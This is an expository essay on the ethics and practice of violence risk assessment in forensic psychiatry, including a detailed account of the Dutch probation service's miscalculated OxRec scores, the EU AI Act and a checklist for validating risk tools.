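Szmukler and Rose (2013) argue in *Risk Assessment in Mental Health Care* that society applies a double standard. Many people without a diagnosis, including men who beat their partners and drinkers who turn aggressive, are at least as dangerous as psychiatric patients. They far outnumber the patients, yet nobody routinely assesses their risk or detains them because of it. Estimates of the share of serious violence due to psychosis range from 3.2% to 9.9%.

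A consistent policy would require a risk assessment for anyone after a triggering event, such as an injury in a fight, a road accident or a neighbour's complaint about threats. Szmukler and Rose do not recommend this. They expect most readers to find such a policy intolerable, and ask why they tolerate these assessments for patients.

They also object that patients bear nearly all the harm of false positives, while the public gains whatever safety detention brings. They use the philosopher Wolff's idea of "moral outrage" to explain why so few people mind. Suppose a train derails and 15 people die. People would feel sympathy if a car had swerved to avoid a deer and landed on the line, but they would demand an inquiry if the track had been faulty. A killing by a psychiatric patient leads to the same demand, because people assume that a service failed to prevent it.

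Szmukler and Rose were writing about general psychiatry, where a referral alone can lead to a risk assessment. Forensic patients are in care because of an offence or serious violence, which would count as a trigger for assessing anyone. That largely answers the objection to assessing them, but not the objection to detaining them for longer than others. The fair comparison is with a prisoner who did the same thing and is released when the sentence ends.

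*Violence risk assessment as a medical intervention*, by the forensic clinicians Roychowdhury and Adshead, similarly compares restriction orders with English sentences of imprisonment for public protection, which also had no fixed end. Judges could pass those sentences only for specified serious offences, and each came with a minimum term, whereas a restriction order has no minimum term and can follow a less serious offence. Some critics consider the order discriminatory because patients can spend much longer in hospital than they would have in prison. The contrast is sharper now that judges can no longer pass the prison sentence.

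Another reply is that dangerous people without a diagnosis do not always go free. Virginia confines some sexual offenders after their sentences, and *Risk assessment tools in criminal justice and forensic psychiatry* (Douglas, Pugh and colleagues, 2017) lists Canada and New Zealand among the places that have used risk tools to justify indeterminate detention after a sentence. *Preventive Confinement of Dangerous Offenders* (Morse, 2004) concludes that purely preventive detention is more common than people assume. The reply is factually correct, but it is a poor justification, because applying a practice to more people does not make it fair. Morse thinks that purely preventive detention violates basic American assumptions about liberty.

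A better reply would identify a morally relevant difference between the two groups. Slobogin (2003), in *A Jurisprudence of Dangerousness*, proposes "undeterrability" as that difference. The state normally protects the public by threatening punishment, but the threat fails with people who characteristically do not know that what they do is a crime, or who would do it despite certain and serious punishment. This distinction is principled, but it does not separate people with a diagnosis from people without one. A man whose voices command him to attack may be undeterrable only while he is ill, and a committed terrorist with no mental disorder may also be undeterrable.

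The law need not make dangerousness the test for detaining patients. Lee and colleagues note that Italy, Spain and Sweden omit it from their criteria for ordinary compulsory admission and rely on grounds such as the need for treatment. Sweden does consider risk for forensic patients under special discharge review. That may be defensible after a serious crime, but it is hard to rebut the charge of discrimination once a patient's illness no longer explains why he is dangerous and a prisoner convicted of the same offence would have been released.

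### Being judged by facts that cannot change

No treatment can change Mr B's VRAG score. Some of its items describe his own conduct, and others describe circumstances he didn't choose, such as whether he grew up with both parents. Douglas suggests calling a prediction unfair if it relies on factors the person is not responsible for, such as age and sex. Past conduct and declared plans are not such factors.

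That distinction works better in prisons than in forensic hospitals. If a man committed his offence while psychotic, he may have been no more responsible for it than for his parents' divorce. If a court found him not guilty by reason of insanity, it has already decided that he was not responsible. A record can also include other people's failures. Crocker and Leclair want researchers to ask whether forensic services set patients up to fail. The VRAG adds three points for failure on an earlier conditional release, whether the patient sought out drugs or his hostel closed and nobody found him another.

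Dropping every such item would make the predictions worse, and the people hurt as a result would not have deserved that harm either. Ogonah and colleagues write that a tool is very unlikely to be accurate in a new setting if it leaves out the strongest risk factors, which are age, sex and previous antisocial or violent behaviour.

Douglas and colleagues suggest judging each item in a tool separately. They compare the problem with racial profiling at airports, which is most objectionable when officers have more specific information that would make race useless as a predictor. An item about childhood should therefore be removed if it doesn't improve the prediction once the assessor knows the patient's adult record and present condition. They warn against removing items before this has been tested, and for most tools the evidence is missing.

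Past offences can also limit the grounds for detaining a patient. Roychowdhury and Adshead cite Walker's proposal that detaining people on error-prone predictions may be defensible only to prevent a kind of harm they have already done. On this view, a man whose only convictions are for assault could not be detained to prevent arson.

None of this helps a patient whose release depends on a score he cannot change. Staff may reasonably start from his history when deciding how closely to look at him. But they should also be able to name something he could do that would change their recommendation, because otherwise he is in effect serving an indefinite sentence for his past.

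### The psychiatrist as carer and assessor

The doctor who treats a forensic patient often writes the report that keeps him in hospital. Several psychiatrists have argued that this abuses the treatment relationship. Douglas and colleagues quote Mullen's view that risk assessment is a proper concern of health professionals only so far as it leads to help that directly or indirectly benefits the person assessed. Buchanan and Grounds take a similar view of commenting on a defendant's risk in court.

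Douglas and colleagues answer that an assessment can benefit the patient by identifying a useful treatment, or by providing the evidence of low risk that a cautious tribunal needs before it will release him. Even longer detention may be in his interests if it prevents an offence that would keep him detained for longer still. That last argument needs care, because anyone can make it about any patient, and it is wrong for a false positive. They also point out that doctors sometimes act against a patient's interests to protect the family or the public, as when controlling an infectious disease.

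Professional guidance supports both caring for the patient and protecting other people. When Roychowdhury and Adshead reviewed it in 2014, Britain's medical regulator, the General Medical Council, told doctors to make the care of their patient their first concern. It also allowed them to warn the partner of a patient with HIV if the patient refused to disclose the infection. The Royal College of Psychiatrists gave similar advice on confidentiality, but neither body explained how to carry out a risk assessment ethically.

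Courts have ruled more clearly on warning others about a patient than on assessing the patient's risk. In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that therapists have a duty to protect others from a dangerous patient. In *W v Egdell*, an English patient lost his case against a psychiatrist who had sent the Home Office an unfavourable report on him. In *Palmer v Tees Health Authority* (1999), an English court found no duty to victims whom nobody could have identified in advance.

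The double role also affects what patients are willing to say. Szmukler and Rose argue that patients who know how much staff worry about violence will wonder whose interests the questions serve, and may hide things, stop following treatment or avoid services. In the Bayesian network for discharged patients, those with violent thoughts had more than three times the risk of those without. A patient who understands this has a strong reason to hide such thoughts from a psychologist. If he does, the estimate becomes less accurate and he loses the chance of help with them.

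Staff also have their own interests. In a 2007 online survey by the Royal College of Psychiatrists, 60% of 1,937 respondents agreed that the main purpose of completing a risk form was to protect the organisation. In a survey of 300 staff at an English mental health trust, 76% of the psychiatrists said that half or fewer of the forms they completed informed their clinical decisions. A patient who suspects that a form is there to protect the hospital may therefore be right, although both surveys are old and neither was limited to forensic services.

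Roychowdhury and Adshead would ask patients to consent to risk assessment. Before a heart patient takes an exercise test, the doctor explains its purpose, the possible results and who will see them, and the patient can refuse. If he does badly, he can still go home. A forensic patient has much more to lose from a bad result, yet staff may assess him without asking. His consent could never be entirely free, since refusing might itself delay his release. But if staff asked, he would at least learn what they are judging and could correct mistakes.

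In 2013 Szmukler and Rose found virtually no studies of psychiatric patients' views on risk assessment. Later Swedish interviews with 20 forensic patients were about court hearings rather than the tools, but the patients thought the doctor's opinion decided the outcome. Roychowdhury and Adshead suspect that patients have little influence in the clinical team either. Staff may assume that a patient is unreliable, and in group discussions they may shout down a colleague who argues for a lower risk. Roychowdhury and Adshead suggest asking the patient to help describe the situations in which he might become violent, since he may know them better than anyone.

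A service could have someone other than the treating doctor write the risk report. The patient could then speak more freely in treatment, at least if his treatment notes stayed out of the assessment. But an outside assessor who meets him twice will miss much of what ward staff see every day, including improvements that would count in his favour.

### The argument that someone must decide anyway

Many of these objections also apply to judgements of risk made without a tool. A tribunal must decide whether a patient goes home. Douglas and colleagues argue that balancing the patient's interests against the public's requires some way of estimating risk, and that tools may be the best available despite their errors. The alternative is a clinician's opinion, which follows no stated rule. Clinicians, like other professionals, tend to overlook evidence that does not fit a theory they already hold.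 The tools' total scores have also predicted better than unaided judgement in direct comparisons.

This argument is strong when a better estimate replaces a worse one, but much weaker when nobody would otherwise have made an estimate. The same tool can also add to detention in one system and reduce it in another. Douglas and colleagues point out that a prisoner at the end of his sentence will normally go free, so an assessment can only extend his detention. A patient under a restriction order will normally stay detained, so a low score may lead to his release.

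The argument also cannot show that risk justifies detaining anyone. If it is wrong to hold recovered patients on statistical grounds, choosing them more accurately only reduces the number of people wronged. The argument also does not excuse using a tool that staff know to be faulty. Roychowdhury and Adshead distinguish the harm of losing one's liberty from the wrong of losing it through a flawed process, which they compare with a trial that admits false evidence. If a hospital in Alberta detained people on the VRAG-R's published percentages after the local study had shown them to be far too high, it would wrong those people in this way as well as harm them.

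Roychowdhury and Adshead prefer structured professional judgement on ethical grounds, because patients can challenge individual ratings and work on the ones that can change. They concede that it is not necessarily more accurate than the other methods. Its defenders also cannot easily cite the evidence that tools predict violence better than clinicians do, because that evidence comes from total scores, which clinicians set aside when they make an HCR-20 judgement.

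Lee and colleagues report that some writers think artificial intelligence raises no serious problem that older tools did not, while others expect it to entrench bias and make it harder to say who is accountable for a mistake. The first group may be right about accuracy, since researchers can check a model's predictions against outcomes even if they cannot explain how it produced them. But a patient needs to be able to contest his own estimate. He can dispute a rating of "lack of insight", and his lawyer can question the psychiatrist who gave it, but both would struggle to challenge a percentage that nobody present can explain.

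A structured assessment that takes 16 hours limits how many people a service can assess, but software that reads medical records could rate every patient every day without anyone asking permission. Szmukler and Rose object to this kind of blanket screening. Lee and colleagues mention pilots of AI risk tools and "early warning systems" at Duke University's hospitals in the United States and the Waypoint Centre in Canada. Szmukler and Rose add that once someone has calculated and recorded a risk, doing nothing about it looks negligent. More scores may therefore lead to more restrictions, even if each score is more accurate than the opinion it replaced.

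### What each use demands

Slobogin argues that the more intrusive an intervention is and the longer it lasts, the higher the risk needed to justify it. Applied to forensic hospitals, this gives a rough ranking:

| Use of the score | Harm if the score is wrong | What staff need before relying on it |
|---|---|---|
| Offering support after discharge | Unneeded visits for some, no help for others | Ranking clearly better than chance; high specificity if places are scarce |
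| Choosing treatment | Months of the wrong therapy, or side effects | Evidence that the problem they treat causes the violence |
| Granting leave | Lost outings and slower progress, or an assault | Current information about the next few hours or days |
| Shortening detention | Someone outside is hurt | High sensitivity, so that a low score is trustworthy |
| Prolonging detention | Months or years of needless confinement | High specificity, accurate local percentages, and no milder way to reduce the risk |

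FoVOx put Mr B's risk of a violent conviction within two years at 11%. With the invented costs used earlier, support was worthwhile above a risk of 2% and detention above 20%. By those thresholds, his score is a good reason to offer him a staffed hostel, but not to keep him on the ward.

**Treatment.** A risk percentage does not show which treatment a patient needs. Correctional services commonly give the most intensive programmes to the people with the highest risk, and forensic hospitals increasingly do the same, although Crocker and Leclair describe the evidence for this model in hospitals as limited. The model has traditionally not counted psychiatric symptoms among the causes of reoffending, so a hospital that applied it strictly could neglect a very ill patient because he was unlikely to hurt anyone. Roychowdhury and Adshead argue that mental health spending in England was similarly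 based on risk rather than need, citing figures from the 2000s in which 4,000 forensic beds took a fifth of the budget.

A two-year risk estimate is of little use for deciding whether to grant a patient leave on a particular day. If Mr B's 11% risk were spread evenly over the two years, his risk on any one day would be about one in 6,600. His real risk on leave depends on whether he has slept, whom he plans to meet and whether a nurse goes with him, none of which FoVOx records. Refusing leave because of a high score also prevents him from building a record of uneventful outings, which is some of the best evidence he could offer a tribunal.

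Ogonah and colleagues advise services not to use a tool in decisions about length of stay unless validation studies have shown that it has high sensitivity. They would allow a tool that has shown high specificity to inform discussions of discharge planning, particularly about who gets follow-up resources. They set no figure for "high" and say that the benchmarks need clarification.

The advice on sensitivity makes most sense for shortening a stay. In the earlier group of 1,000, only 3.4% of the patients below FoVOx's highly sensitive 5% threshold would commit a violent offence, compared with 11% of the whole group. A tribunal could reasonably count such a score in a patient's favour. High sensitivity does not help the patients above the threshold, most of whom would not offend violently either. To hold any of them longer, a hospital would also need high specificity, which Ogonah and colleagues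 say may best protect patients' rights. Even at the more specific 20% threshold, most flagged patients would be false positives.

Douglas and colleagues distinguish between refusing a prisoner parole and detaining him after his sentence ends. A prisoner wrongly refused parole still serves no more than the sentence he deserved. Detention after the sentence has no such limit, so avoiding false positives matters much more there. Most restricted patients in England have no sentence to measure against, but a tribunal could estimate how long a prisoner would have served for the same act. The longer a patient is detained beyond that point, the less weight a score should carry against him.

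In later work, Slobogin argues that an indeterminate sentence requires that the person has committed a crime or behaved in an imminently risky way, that the risk is proportionate to the intervention, and that the intervention is the least drastic one that will reduce the risk. Most forensic patients already meet the first condition on admission. A risk score is relevant to the second but cannot show that the third is met, because that depends on what else is available. If a hostel with supervised medication would protect the public as well as the ward does, Mr B should go to the hostel even if his score is high.

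## Installing, checking and regulating a tool

All these uses of a score depend on the computer calculating it as the tool's developers intended. For about seven years, nobody noticed that a reoffending tool Dutch probation officers relied on was miscalculating scores.

OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism) is a tool that researchers at the University of Oxford published in 2016. Dutch probation officers, who advise prosecutors, judges and prisons about suspects and convicted people, used it more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. The Dutch Justice and Security Inspectorate read the source code and training material, interviewed staff, and published its findings in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* on 12 February 2026.

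The Dutch probation service's experience is relevant to forensic hospitals, although most of these people are not forensic patients. OxRec closely resembles FoVOx, since Fazel helped to develop both and both are Cox regressions fitted to Swedish data. Like the probation service, a hospital that installs such a tool has to copy a published formula into its own software, decide how staff should answer each item, and tell them what to do with the result. One of the Dutch errors also affected people with psychosis in particular.

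### Three faults in the code

The Dutch version of OxRec uses 13 facts, including age, sex, length of detention, income and drug misuse. It gives percentages for any reoffending and for violent reoffending within one and two years, and labels the risk low, medium or high. It has one formula for detained people and another for everyone else. The Inspectorate found three faults in the probation service's software, all dating from 2018, when the service introduced the tool:

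- The software applied each formula to the wrong group. This raised the estimates for people who were not in detention and lowered them for people who were.
- It treated anyone detained for less than six months as not detained.
- When estimating general reoffending, it gave drug misuse a weight of 0.512 instead of 0.571.

The wrong weight for drug misuse had little effect on the risk estimate by itself. It lowered the hazard ratio from 1.77 to 1.67, so a person who misuses drugs and whose estimated risk should have been 40% would get about 38%.

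The other two faults cancelled out for one group. The software counted someone detained for three months as not detained, but because the formulas were swapped, that person got the right one. Four invented test cases show how a spot check could miss the problem:

| Test case | Correct formula | Formula the software used | Does the test reveal a fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not detained | Non-detained | Detained | Yes |
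| Detained 3 months, no drug misuse | Detained | Detained | No |
| Detained 3 months, drug misuse | Detained | Detained, with the wrong drug weight | Yes |
| Detained 18 months | Detained | Non-detained | Yes |

A tester who tried only the second case would have approved the software. The government's reply, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), confirms that the service repaired the swap in autumn 2025 but mentions no repair to the six-month rule. If the service repaired only the swap, it would have begun applying the wrong formula to people with short detentions.

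### What the 21% means

The best-known figure from the inspection, that OxRec put about 21% of cases in the wrong risk category for general reoffending, comes from a computer simulation. The Inspectorate listed all of the more than 2.9 million possible combinations of answers and calculated the risk for each one twice, once with the formula as the developers intended it and once as the probation service had installed it. The second calculation included the three software faults and the service's handling of two missing items, severe mental illness and migration background.

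| | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Right category | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Average underestimate | 4.9 percentage points | 1 point |
| Average overestimate | 6.2 points | 0.8 points |
| Largest errors | More than 15 points | About 5 points |

The errors were smaller for violence because the two formulas differ less there.

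These are shares of combinations, not of people, although the inspection report and the ministry's letter both use the word "cases". In a list of every combination, half the entries are women and half have a severe mental illness, unlike in any probation caseload. As an invented example, suppose the faults change the category for 40% of combinations with a severe mental illness and 2% of the others. The simulation would give 21%, but if only 5% of real clients had such an illness, about 4% of clients would be in the wrong category. The share of real clients in the wrong category could also be above 21% if many have risks close to a boundary between categories.

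The simulation also measures only how far the software departed from the intended formula, not how far either was from the rate at which people reoffended. It cannot show whether a wrong category changed an officer's advice or a judge's sentence, and the Inspectorate did not investigate this. The inspectors found 97 published judgments that mention an OxRec estimate, all for general reoffending, where the errors were larger. Dutch courts publish only some of their judgments, so the full number must be higher.

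### Swedish prisoners and Dutch suspects

Even with correct software, the Dutch service would have been using a formula developed for a different population. OxRec's developers estimated its weights from data on 37,100 people who had been in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. The service used it for prisoners, but also for people with community sentences and unconvicted suspects.

Before the service adopted OxRec, the developers tested it on 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012. The AUC was 0.68, compared with 0.75 in Sweden. That is about as good as the pooled result for the HCR-20, so the lower AUC is not a reason to reject the tool. But OxRec greatly overestimated how many people would reoffend. The developers corrected this by scaling everyone's risk down by the same factor, and kept the weights from the Swedish model.

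This test used the published formula, but the service then installed a different version, so the AUC of 0.68 does not describe the scores that officers saw. Swapping the formulas for detained and non-detained people probably makes the ranking less accurate, but the service never validated the installed version.

The service also used different definitions from the Swedish data for 11 of the 13 items. The Swedish data counted people as employed only if they had at least four hours of paid work a month, while Dutch officers also counted volunteering and looking after children. A stay-at-home parent therefore got the weight that the model had learned from people with paid jobs. The developers wrote that the differences in definitions might have contributed to the weaker result.

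The service's version left out two items from the original OxRec, migration background and severe mental illness. The service dropped migration background because the Dutch constitution forbids unequal treatment by ethnicity. Everyone instead received 30.75% of that item's weight, which was the proportion of the Swedish prisoners with a migration background. Severe mental illness, such as psychosis, was missing from the Dutch test data, so the software treated everybody as not having it, and an officer who knew that a client had schizophrenia could not enter it.

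The Inspectorate accepts that filling in a fixed value can work when researchers test a model on a whole population, but it objects to using one to estimate an individual's risk. The proper way to remove an item is to refit the whole model, because the weights depend on one another. In FoVOx, for example, the weight for a current drug problem is close to zero only because another item covers drug problems at any time in life. If a service deleted the lifetime item and kept the weight for a current problem, drug problems would barely affect the estimated risk.

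The inspectors conclude that people with severe mental illness received scores that were too low. The scores were too low by the Swedish formula, but it is unknown whether they were too low compared with these people's actual reoffending. Among the VRAG's Canadian patients, schizophrenia was associated with less reoffending, so whether severe mental illness raises or lowers predicted risk can depend on whom the developers studied. Forensic services have the most reason to compare the scores with actual reoffending, since most of their patients would be scored wrongly on this item.

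### Neighbourhood and income

Migration background was dropped from OxRec, but the tool kept a neighbourhood score that is related to it. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck argued that this score could lead to ethnic profiling, because people with a migration background are concentrated in certain areas.

Maas, Legters and Fazel replied that year that the Dutch version did not ask about ethnicity, and that the neighbourhood score changed the estimated risk by only 0 to 2% on average. The responsible minister told parliament that the item reflected socioeconomic status, not ethnicity or origin. Van Dijck had argued that socioeconomic status can act as a proxy for ethnicity, and neither reply addressed this.

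The claim that neighbourhood and income barely change the result also creates a legal problem for the tool's defenders. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights lists the two items as likely proxies for race or nationality. It accepts them only under strict conditions, including proof that they substantially improve the tool and that no reasonable alternative exists. An item with little effect is unlikely to meet the first condition. The Inspectorate found that the service had not compared OxRec with and without the two items, and concluded that using it in this form was prohibited. The ministry wrote more cautiously that the items might lead to indirect discrimination and that the service would investigate.

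The inspectors did not show that OxRec overestimated the risk of people with a migration background. Showing this would require knowing how often those people actually reoffended and deciding which kind of fairness matters. Refitting the model without the two items would be much easier. If its accuracy hardly changed, the service could drop the items.

### How officers used the score

The probation service's manuals describe OxRec as a support for professional judgement, but in practice the software and training gave its score considerable weight. Officers had to complete OxRec for every client, and the software copied the percentage and label into the report. It showed officers the result immediately before asking for their own final rating. This order encourages anchoring, where people's estimates shift towards the first number they see.

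A training podcast told officers that their own judgement was no more reliable than a coin toss. It also suggested that officers who disagreed with OxRec could check how close the percentage was to the next category and adjust their rating. The Inspectorate saw a risk of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too much.

The coin comparison was misleading. In direct comparisons, tools' total scores have predicted better than unaided judgement, but that does not mean judgement is worthless. OxRec, with an AUC of 0.68, would also make many ranking errors. Given one person who reoffended and one who did not, it would score the wrong person as higher risk about a third of the time.

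Officers' final ratings matched OxRec's in 78% of cases, which is weak evidence that officers copied the tool. Two people who each rated clients at random, half low, 30% medium and 20% high, would agree 38% of the time by chance, and officers and OxRec drew on many of the same facts. An earlier study by VU Amsterdam, a Dutch university, found that the OxRec score and the client's criminal record influenced the final rating most, though it did not find the score decisive. For violence, the score was the strongest influence. The inspectors interviewed five officers, some of whom said that OxRec counted as much as their own estimate or could settle a doubtful case. Some also said that they still had to justify their rating fully and could depart from the score.

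Officers had to give reasons for disagreeing with OxRec. A record of overrides is useful, but asking for reasons only when officers disagree makes agreement the easier choice. It would be better for officers to record and explain their own rating first, then see the score, then enter a final rating. The service could then count how often officers changed their rating after seeing the score and check whether those changes improved the predictions.

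The labels could also mislead, because "high" stood for three different levels of risk. In OxRec, it meant a risk above 50% for general reoffending and above 30% for violence. For sexual offending, the service used the Static-99R, whose "high" category starts at 19.6%, and the software showed officers the label and the points for each item but no percentage.

### The warning and the pause

The Inspectorate told the probation organisations about its first findings in July 2025. It considered suspending OxRec logical if they could not fix the tool quickly. The service warned that stopping would badly disrupt its work, and it paused the tool only on 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. At the usual rate, officers would have completed about 25,000 more assessments in those seven months, though the service repaired the swapped formulas partway through. The ministry said the delay was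 due to the need to prepare staff carefully.

Officers now assess risk without OxRec, using a structured questionnaire and a colleague's review. Nobody knows whether this makes their advice better or worse. The service still uses the Static-99R and two related tools. The inspectors found no coding faults in them, but nobody has validated the two related tools on Dutch offenders.

The Dutch government intends to bring OxRec back after a full check of the software and the other improvements. In written answers published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, it promised a progress report in autumn 2026. In further answers, it said the report would cover the effects on public safety.

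The ministry regretted the errors but said it was impossible to establish afterwards whether they had changed officers' advice, because nobody can reconstruct a human judgement. That is true of a single client, but the service could still study the effect across many clients. The inspectors note that the service could have used the data collected since 2018 to retrain OxRec. If it still has those data, it could recalculate the old scores, identify the people whom the software miscategorised, and compare officers' ratings of them with ratings of similar people whom it categorised correctly. If officers mostly followed the wrong scores, that would be much stronger evidence of automation bias than the 78%. The recalculation would miss people with severe mental illness, because officers could not record it in the tool.

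### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling them (automatically evaluating them using personal data) or assessing their personality. The Inspectorate considers that OxRec seems at first sight to fit this description. The ban does not apply because an officer makes the final estimate and uses other information. Automation bias also matters legally, because the more often officers simply accept the score, the harder it becomes to argue that a person made the assessment.

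A tool that is not banned can still be "high-risk", a category that includes AI used by or for law enforcement authorities to assess the risk of reoffending. The Act requires risk management, suitable data, technical documentation, automatic logs, human oversight, accuracy and security for these systems. A forensic hospital less clearly counts as acting for law enforcement than a probation service does. The argument that it counts is stronger in Sweden, where forensic care is a criminal sentence. The Act does not govern hospitals in England.

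According to the Inspectorate, OxRec has until 2 August 2030 to meet most of these duties because it was already in use. That is 12 years after the service installed it. An older system can come under the rules sooner if its design changes significantly, so retraining OxRec might bring the date forward. The Act originally set a date of August 2026 for new systems of this kind, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest. A service planning to buy a tool should check which date now applies.

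### Whether a regression formula is an AI system

These duties apply only if OxRec is an "AI system". The Act's definition covers machine-based systems that operate with some autonomy and infer from their input how to produce outputs such as predictions. The definition makes learning after installation optional, so the probation service was wrong to argue that OxRec did not qualify because it does not keep learning.

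Whether OxRec "infers" anything is harder to settle, but the Inspectorate thinks it does. OxRec's developers gave a computer data on 37,100 prisoners, labelled with who had reoffended and when, and the computer worked out how the risk factors related to reoffending, as in supervised machine learning. The inspectors exclude the Static-99R and its two related tools on the grounds that people devised their scoring rules.

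Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026), in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening*, find the argument about OxRec plausible but leave the question open. In a Cox regression, researchers decide which variables to include and how they combine, and the computer estimates only the weights. A neural network can also discover combinations that nobody specified. A court could require such discovery before accepting that a system infers.

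But Bijlsma and colleagues also show why this distinction is hard to maintain. Naive Bayes, a method common in spam filters, only estimates weights within a fixed structure, yet computer scientists call it machine learning. The label seems to depend partly on who is using the method and why. Statisticians often want to explain a relationship, while machine learning is used to predict new cases, which is also OxRec's purpose. The European Commission's guidelines also support a broad reading, but they are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice will have to decide.

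They are equally unconvinced by the exclusion of the Static-99R. Its points also come from statistical research, and the exception for rules made by people seems to have been meant for simple programs that sort or filter records.

Both a broad and a narrow definition have awkward results. A broad one could bring ordinary statistics used in schools, banks and medicine under the Act. A narrow one would exclude a formula that can affect someone's liberty, even though the Act expressly lists its field as high-risk.

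Under the Inspectorate's reasoning, FoVOx would be an AI system, since its developers used the same method. A Bayesian network with tables learned from patient data would probably be one too. A VRAG form filled in on paper would not, because no machine is involved, so a hospital could avoid the Act by using paper forms, even if a tribunal used the results in the same way.

The dispute matters for enforcement, but it is a poor guide to which tools need checking, because swapping two formulas would have done the same damage in a simple points scale.

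### Data protection and medical devices

Data-protection law already applied to OxRec. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to carry out an impact assessment before they process data in ways likely to put people's rights at high risk, and the Dutch rules count profiling like OxRec's as such processing. The probation service had assessed its advisory work as a whole, but the Inspectorate found that this assessment did not mention the algorithms. The service has since commissioned an assessment for OxRec. A forensic hospital would have at least as strong a duty, because its tools combine criminal records with health data. Britain has kept a similar requirement in its own law.

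The regulation also restricts fully automated decisions. The Dutch data-protection authority advises that a person who reviews an automated result must understand how the system produced it. Probation officers could not see OxRec's weights, so they could not tell which facts had raised a client's score. But they could see the points for each item in the three sexual offending tools.

Medical-device law may also apply to some forensic tools. The EU's rules cover software that its manufacturer intends for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, predicting or treating a disease. Violence is not a disease, so the rules may not cover a tool intended only to estimate the risk of reconviction for a court. They would probably cover a program that recommends medication for psychosis, and its manufacturer would need evidence of safety and performance before selling it. Hospital staff who use a court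 tool to choose treatment may therefore be using it for a purpose that nobody has assessed. If a device contains AI and needs approval from an outside body, the AI Act also generally treats it as high-risk.

### A checklist for a forensic service

The probation service had no single person or group responsible for its tools, no schedule for validating them and too few software tests to catch the faults. A hospital could avoid most of these problems with a few routine checks:

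1. **Test the code.** Someone who did not write the software should calculate a set of published or invented cases by hand and compare the results. The cases should cover every formula and every answer, and staff should repeat the test after each change.
2. **Compare the definitions.** If staff answer an item differently from the original researchers, or cannot answer it at all, the service should not assume that the published accuracy still applies.
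3. **Validate locally.** The service should compare predicted and actual rates among its own patients, both overall and for each main group. Swapping OxRec's formulas pushed the two groups' estimates in opposite directions, so the overall average could have looked right.
4. **Log judgements and overrides.** The record should hold the clinician's first rating, the score, the final rating and the reasons for it.
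5. **Keep the inputs.** If someone finds a fault, the service can then recalculate old scores and tell the patients affected, their lawyers and the tribunal.
6. **Set a review date and a rule for stopping.** One named person should have the authority to suspend the tool, and staff should know in advance how they will work without it.

Local validation is slow in a small service. Suppose a hospital discharges 50 patients a year and its tool gives them an average risk of 10% over two years. After two years of discharges, the hospital would expect ten of the 100 patients to be violent. Even if the tool is accurate, the number could range from about five to 16 by chance. The hospital would notice an error as large as the VRAG-R's in Alberta, where the real rate was less than a quarter of the predicted one, but probably not a tool that overstated risk by half. It would also wait at least four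 years for this result, and longer if it counted convictions. Hospitals that use the same tool could pool their results to find smaller errors.

The Dutch probation service could have tested the OxRec code in an afternoon. It also carried out tens of thousands of assessments a year, enough to compare predicted and actual reoffending for detained and non-detained people within about three years of introducing the tool.
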